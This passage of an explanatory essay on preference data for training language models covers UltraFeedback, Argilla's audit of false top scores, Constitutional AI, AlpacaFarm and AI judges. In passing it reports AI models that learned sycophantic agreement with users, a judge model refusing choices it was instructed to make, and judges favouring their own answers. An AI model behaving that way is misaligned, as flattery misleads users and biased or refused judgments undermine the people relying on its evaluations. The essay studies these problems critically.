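Ali and colleagues trained language models directly, so their results are better evidence of how the labeler pool affects a model than a test of reward models would be. But they don't show what would happen in a commercial model, which goes through much more training of other kinds.

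A class could test the middle claim with Community Alignment. Students would train one reward model on women's choices and another on men's, using the same prompts and equal amounts of data, then train two more on random halves of the labelers. If the first two models disagree about new answers no more often than the second two, gender made no detectable difference. Students can't do this with Anthropic's dataset because it doesn't identify the labelers.

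## Synthetic preference data and AI feedback: whether they remove the question

It is easy to find out who made the choices in a synthetic preference dataset. The labels come either from an automatic rule or from a judge model, a language model that rates or compares answers. For UltraFeedback, the dataset that many tutorials load, the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4. The question of whose preferences the finished model learns still remains, because UltraFeedback's makers chose the judge and told it what to reward.

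### Building UltraFeedback

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, made the dataset in four steps:

1. They gathered 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, including 20,000 from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Two smaller sources, TruthfulQA and FalseQA, contain questions that invite false answers or rest on false premises.
2. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 17, and each model wrote an answer. The pool ranged from GPT-4 to small open models such as Alpaca 7B. It included strong and weak members of the same families, so that one writing style wouldn't always go with good answers.
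3. GPT-4 read the four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, giving a written reason for every score.
4. In a separate request for each answer, GPT-4 wrote a critique and gave an overall score from 1 to 10.

The models that wrote the answers also had instructions. Each received a randomly chosen principle, such as sticking to known facts or showing uncertainty with words like "probably". Two answers to the same prompt may therefore differ because the models had different instructions.

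GPT-4's instructions for scoring instruction-following begin "Evaluate alignment between output and intent" and define each score in a few words, such as "No alignment" for a 1 and "Near alignment, minor deviations" for a 4. For the overall score, they define only the two ends of the scale. Argilla, a data annotation company whose software includes a version of these prompts, defines helpfulness by how correct and informative an answer is. People who want a short answer might define it differently.

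The judge and its prompt do the work of the labelers and their instructions. Each of the four decisions that Coyne lists for human projects still has an answer:

| Decision | InstructGPT | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels | About 40 screened contractors | GPT-4 |
| What instructions they get | A written document, plus a chat room for questions | Prompts that define the scores |
| How someone checks the work | Against the researchers' own rankings | Against three students' choices on 400 pairs |
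| How judgments combine | One reward model learns from all the rankings | An average or overall score decides which answer is "chosen" |

The check on GPT-4 used only 400 pairs, and only 100 of those came from UltraFeedback. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 55–58% of the time. The students could also call a tie, so guessing would produce about 33% agreement.

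### From sixteen scores to one preference pair

One of the paper's examples is a user's question about the "general consensus best time" to take vitamin D. The paper gives only the instruction-following scores, so the other scores in this table are invented to show how binarization works.

| Answer from | Length in words | Instruction-following | Truthfulness | Honesty | Helpfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
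| Falcon 40B | About 45 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4 | About 100 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | About 285 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.75 |
| UltraLM 13B | About 185 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.25 |

A team that averages the scores would mark Llama 2's answer as "chosen" and could pick one of the other three at random as "rejected". If it picks GPT-4's answer, the pair shows that Llama 2's answer won but leaves out the margin of 0.25, the other two answers and all of GPT-4's reasons.

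The simple average also contains a value judgment. If the team counted honesty three times, GPT-4's answer would come first, by 4.67 to 4.5.

The real scores are higher for the longer answers, and the two longest both got a 5. GPT-4 marked its own answer down because it "could provide more detail", and Cui and colleagues call the criticism accurate. But the user asked only for the best time to take the supplement, and GPT-4's answer recommended taking it with a fatty meal and perhaps in the morning, which many people would probably find sufficient.

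### Bad answers with a score of 10

Argilla found a more basic problem while preparing data for its chat model, Notus. Its staff sorted the chosen answers by score and read the ones at the top. Argilla reports that some had the highest possible overall score, 10, although GPT-4's critique of the same answer was very negative. The staff identified hundreds of such cases, reported the fault to UltraFeedback's makers, and later narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples.

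The 2,000 cases are less than 1% of the roughly 256,000 answers. However, an answer wrongly given a 10 beats or ties with every other answer to its prompt, so it will usually become the "chosen" one. If the cases all involve different prompts, they could affect about 3% of the preference pairs.

Argilla rebuilt the pairs from the average of the four separate scores instead of the faulty overall score, which changed the chosen answer in about half of the cases. The fault can explain only a small part of that change. Most of it must come from GPT-4 ranking the answers differently under the two sets of instructions, or from how each version settled ties. With four answers to choose from, a 50% match corresponds to a kappa of only 0.33, even though the same judge supplied both sets of scores.

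According to Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1*, Notus differs from an earlier model, Zephyr, only in its preference data. Notus won 91.4% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval, a chatbot test, compared with 90.6% for Zephyr. On another test, MT-Bench, Notus scored 7.30 and Zephyr 7.34. Argilla presents the AlpacaEval result as an improvement, but with about 800 test prompts, a gap of 0.8 points could easily be chance. Changing half of the labels barely changed the scores. Argilla found the fault by reading the data, and the benchmarks alone would not have revealed it.

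Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI pointed out another problem with Argilla's version. UltraFeedback includes prompts from TruthfulQA, a common test, so the results of Notus and Zephyr on that test are probably unreliable. Argilla said it would remove these prompts in future releases.

Argilla also left open which kind of score would work better once the fault was fixed. Cui and colleagues had made a similar comparison by training two reward models on a mixture of datasets. The one with the four separate scores predicted people's choices 71.0% of the time on average, and the one with overall scores 69.9%. The fault may account for some of this small difference if the training data contained it.

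### The two stages of Constitutional AI

Anthropic had already used AI feedback for a narrower purpose. In its earlier work, crowdworkers had labeled both helpfulness and harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept the human labels for helpfulness but replaced those for harm with the judgments of a model guided by a "constitution" of 16 short principles.

The first stage produces example answers. A model trained only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke bad behavior. In the paper's example, the prompt asks for help hacking a neighbor's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then have the model criticize its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite it. In the example, the new answer advises against hacking. They repeat this to get four revisions per prompt, then fine-tune a fresh model on the revised answers and ordinary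 helpful ones.

The second stage produces preference labels. The fine-tuned model writes two new answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model reads both answers and one of the 16 principles, then picks the better answer in a multiple-choice format. Under one principle, the better answer is the one a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. The researchers combined about 183,000 of these comparisons with 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both and used it for reinforcement learning.

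Zhao's slides get the second stage wrong. They show the original answer labeled "rejected" and the revised one "chosen", and state that the reward model needs no human labels. In the paper, the revised answers are training examples for the first stage, and the preference labels come from the feedback model, which compares two new answers. Zhao's version would assume that every revision is an improvement. Bai and colleagues found that revisions became less harmful but also less helpful, so labeling all of them "chosen" could have rewarded the loss of helpfulness.

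A comparison can also record doubt. If the feedback model gave answer A a probability of 70%, the researchers trained the reward model towards 70%, which worked much better than recording an outright win for A. The feedback model became overconfident when it reasoned step by step first, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. A 60% label affects the reward model like a 60–40 vote among labelers, but it reflects a model's confidence under one principle, not the share of people who would choose that answer.

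Crowdworkers judged the resulting model more harmless than one trained on human labels for harm. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of AI feedback, because the instructions had also changed. The researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones if both were equally harmless. The crowdworkers who supplied the older labels had no such instruction and probably rewarded evasiveness. Giving them better instructions might have produced some of the same improvement.

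### What AlpacaFarm's 65% and 66% measure

Zhao's slides report that simulated labelers agree with people about 65% of the time, nearly as often as people agree with each other (about 66%). Zhao then asks students whether this makes AI judges "good enough".

The figures come from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which presents a system for testing RLHF methods cheaply. Both measure how often a judge matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers, not how often two individuals agreed. A pool of 13 simulated labelers, made from three OpenAI models with different prompts, matched the majority 65% of the time, and a fourth crowdworker matched it 66% of the time. A majority is usually easier to match than one person. If the workers were similar and judged independently, two of them would have agreed on between 62% and 66% of pairs.

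The crowdworkers had also passed a hiring test that measured their agreement with the researchers, as 16 of 34 applicants did. During the project, the researchers dropped one worker whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. That worker may have been clicking at random, but the same check could remove a careful person with different taste. Dropping such workers also raises the remaining group's agreement with GPT-4.

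Even without these complications, similar agreement rates wouldn't show that people and AI judges have the same preferences. Suppose the majority prefers the longer answer on 65 of 100 pairs and the shorter one on 35:

| Judge | Matches the majority | Where the judge differs |
|---|---|---|
| A fourth crowdworker | 66 of 100 | Here and there, on all kinds of pairs |
| A program that always picks the longer answer | 65 of 100 | On every pair where the majority prefers the shorter answer |

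A reward model trained on enough labels from workers like the first can learn when a short answer is better, but one trained on the program's labels would learn that longer is always better. The comparison is plausible because AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers chose the longer answer 62% of the time.

Cui and colleagues' data gives a real example of averages that hide differences. People and GPT-4 compared answers from Cui and colleagues' trained model with those of other models. Overall, the trained model won 64% of comparisons according to people and 67% according to GPT-4. But on one set of prompts, people gave it 68% and GPT-4 gave it 57%, while on another, people gave it 46% and GPT-4 gave it 61%.

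AI judges are also more consistent than people. In AlpacaFarm, a single crowdworker's choice differed from the majority of three others on about 35% of pairs, compared with about 10% for repeated GPT-4 judgments. To imitate human labelers more closely, Dubois and colleagues randomly flipped a quarter of the simulated labels. When they trained on human labels or on these noisy ones, pushing the reward higher improved the models at first and later made them worse. When they trained on GPT-4's labels without the added noise, the models seemed to keep improving. A student who practices on GPT-4's labels could therefore wrongly conclude that more optimization is also safe with human data.

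The most direct test was to train on each kind of label and have people judge the results. The starting model won 44% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model. Training raised this to 50% with GPT-4's labels and 55% with human labels, so GPT-4's labels produced about half the improvement that human labels did. However, the same group of crowdworkers provided both the human labels and the final judgments, and another group might have found a smaller difference. AlpacaFarm is more convincing for its main purpose, comparing training methods, because it ranked 11 models almost exactly as the human evaluations did, at about one twenty-fifth of the cost.

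### Habits that judge models pass on

AlpacaFarm randomized the order of answers because its simulated labelers often preferred whichever came first. When ChatGPT was the judge, it sometimes refused to choose because the matter depended on personal preference, even though its instructions required a choice, so AlpacaFarm made words such as "Neither" and "Both" less likely in its replies. Refusing was a reasonable response to some questions, but a forced choice turns a refusal into an ordinary preference, just as it does when a human labeler has no preference.

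Lambert also cites research showing that language models are inconsistent judges and prefer their own answers. Models don't always favor their own answers, though. GPT-4 ranked its own advice on vitamin D third of four for instruction-following.

A more recent paper, *Helpful or Safe?*, rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs with other reward models to examine what a judge's labels favor. Two general-purpose scorers agreed with UltraFeedback's labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained to judge safety agreed on only 45.2%. The paper interprets this as a sign that the labels favor helpfulness over safety.

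This interpretation slightly overstates the result. Cui and colleagues deliberately added no safety conversations to UltraFeedback. A pair of responses about vitamin D or French grammar gives a safety scorer little to measure, and a scorer that ignored the labels would agree with them half the time. The 45.2% agreement is only just far enough below 50% to be unlikely by chance. It shows that someone who trains on UltraFeedback shouldn't expect the labels to teach safety, but it is weaker evidence that they teach the opposite.

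Newer open models also get much of their preference data from AI. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI trained a model using "delta learning", which is based on the idea that the difference in quality between two answers matters more than how good either one is. The developers therefore paired decent answers with deliberately worse ones, and used preference training to improve the model's reasoning as well as its fit with people's values.

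*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) gives the exact mixture. For 125,000 pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected answers, and no person or AI model compared them. For another 125,000 pairs, GPT-4.1 selected the chosen and rejected answers from the outputs of 23 open models.

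When two models differ this much in ability, the bigger one will usually write the better answer, so labeling by model size works reasonably well, and the occasional wrong label does little harm. The greater risk is that, because the bigger model's answer is always preferred, training also rewards that model's other habits. In the smaller version of Olmo 3, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with users to please them) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high after the final stage of training. Training on only the GPT-judged pairs led to less of it than training on only the pairs labeled by model size.

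A likely explanation is that the larger Qwen model agrees with users more readily than the tiny one, so the pairs reward agreement even when their topics are neutral. The model could therefore learn flattery without any person preferring it. But these results don't show that human labels would have been better, since labelers can also reward flattery.

Outsiders could investigate this only because the developers had documented their data. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an earlier family of models from the same institute, also has sections on turning prompts into preference data and on testing the choice of data. Even with this openness, datasets are still hard to compare. *When Data is the Algorithm*, a study of open preference datasets including Tülu's and UltraFeedback, found that it was hard to tell how the datasets' makers had selected preferences or how well individual pairs reflected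 human judgment.

### Whose choices replace the labelers'?

One argument for AI feedback is that developers don't have to rely on a handful of people, such as the 20 or so crowdworkers who produced most of Anthropic's data. Fatigue doesn't affect a judge model's labels after 200 pairs, and developers can publish its instructions. Bai and colleagues point out that the combined effect of tens of thousands of human labels is impossible to summarize, whereas readers can go through 16 principles and object to one of them.

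The instructions are also easy to change. When Anthropic's model became too preachy, the researchers rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, and the model's behavior seemed to improve. Lambert says one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and one AI judgment costs less than a cent. At those prices, relabeling 10,000 pairs under new instructions would cost at least $10,000 with people and less than $100 with a judge model.

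The opposing argument is that a judge model's labels reflect the choices of the company that trained it. OpenAI trained GPT-4 with RLHF, so UltraFeedback's labels may depend on people who are less well documented than InstructGPT's contractors. They also depend on OpenAI's other decisions about what GPT-4 should value. A team that downloads UltraFeedback can see at most the scoring prompts.

AlpacaFarm's results suggest that these hidden choices matter more than the visible ones. The underlying model caused more of the variation between simulated labelers than the prompts did, even though two of the GPT-4 prompts included an explicit preference for longer or shorter answers. Cui and colleagues repeated their evaluation with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using the same prompts as for GPT-4. Their models' average win rate was 76% when Claude judged and 67% when GPT-4 did.

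The second argument is stronger, because AI feedback changes whose judgments a dataset depends on but doesn't end the dependence. However, it is unknown how much of an AI judge's behavior comes from its original labelers, and pretraining or written guidelines may matter more. The labelers' hidden influence is also easier to test than it would be with people. A team can have AI judges from two companies label the same pairs and read the cases where they differ, for less than any human project would cost.

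Two judge models can still share a bias, and neither can show what a population thinks. In Coyne's terms, a judge model fits the extension role but can't replace a representative sample. If 60 of 100 people object to an answer about picking locks, the developer learns something about the public, whereas asking GPT-4 100 times shows only how consistent GPT-4 is.

### How guides explain AI feedback

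Chapter 12 of Lambert's textbook covers synthetic data and gives newcomers a good account of why AI feedback spread. It discusses the difference in price between human and AI feedback and the tendencies of judge models. Lambert also reports that leading companies still regard human preferences as a competitive advantage. Lambert recommends that beginners start with AI feedback and expects larger projects to add human data later.

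The chapter's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. In *Lecture 7*, Lambert calls this a colloquial rule from early debates. The description of AI feedback fits AlpacaFarm's results well, but "low bias" understates the bias in human labels. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers preferred answers with lists 69% of the time, compared with 63% for the simulated labelers, and both groups favored longer answers about equally. A reader who takes the rule literally might wrongly expect human labels to remove the preference for longer answers.

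Lambert's chapter correctly explains that in Constitutional AI a model produces the preference labels by comparing two answers. It says the answers come from an earlier RLHF dataset, but in the paper Anthropic's fine-tuned model wrote both. The chapter also describes rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for a single prompt. One example, for a museum exhibit, has ten criteria, including that the answer names exactly five artifacts. Usually one language model writes the rubric and another applies it, so AI can now supply the labeling instructions as well as the labels.

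UltraFeedback gets much less attention, although Lambert credits it with starting the wave of interest in DPO. The chapter doesn't describe its four scores or its instructions, or mention the fault that Argilla found. Much of the chapter's mathematics is about distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Readers therefore learn in detail how to copy a stronger model's behavior, but not how to check a judge's labels before training on them.

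Zhao's slides include the best question on the subject and a useful summary of Constitutional AI as a shift from labeling outputs to writing principles. Zhao also warns that AI judges prefer long answers and answers they wrote themselves. But the slides' account of AlpacaFarm leaves out the majority vote and the worker whom the researchers dropped, and students need to know about both to answer the question about "good enough" well.

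Argilla's tutorials teach learners to build such a dataset. Argilla's *UltraFeedback* reproduces the process in an openly simplified form, with two answers per prompt and one overall rating instead of four separate scores, to save requests to GPT-4. Another Argilla tutorial uses Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. According to the tutorial, readers can substitute "any other LLM of your choice" to improve the results. It presents this as one setting in the code, though the same change in a project with human labelers would mean replacing all of them.

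A shorter online guide, Illustrated RLHF's *Constitutional AI & AI Feedback*, warns that cheap AI labels can carry over the biases of the judge and its constitution, and recommends that people audit the labels. Argilla's staff found the false 10s through such an audit, by sorting the answers and reading the ones at the top.
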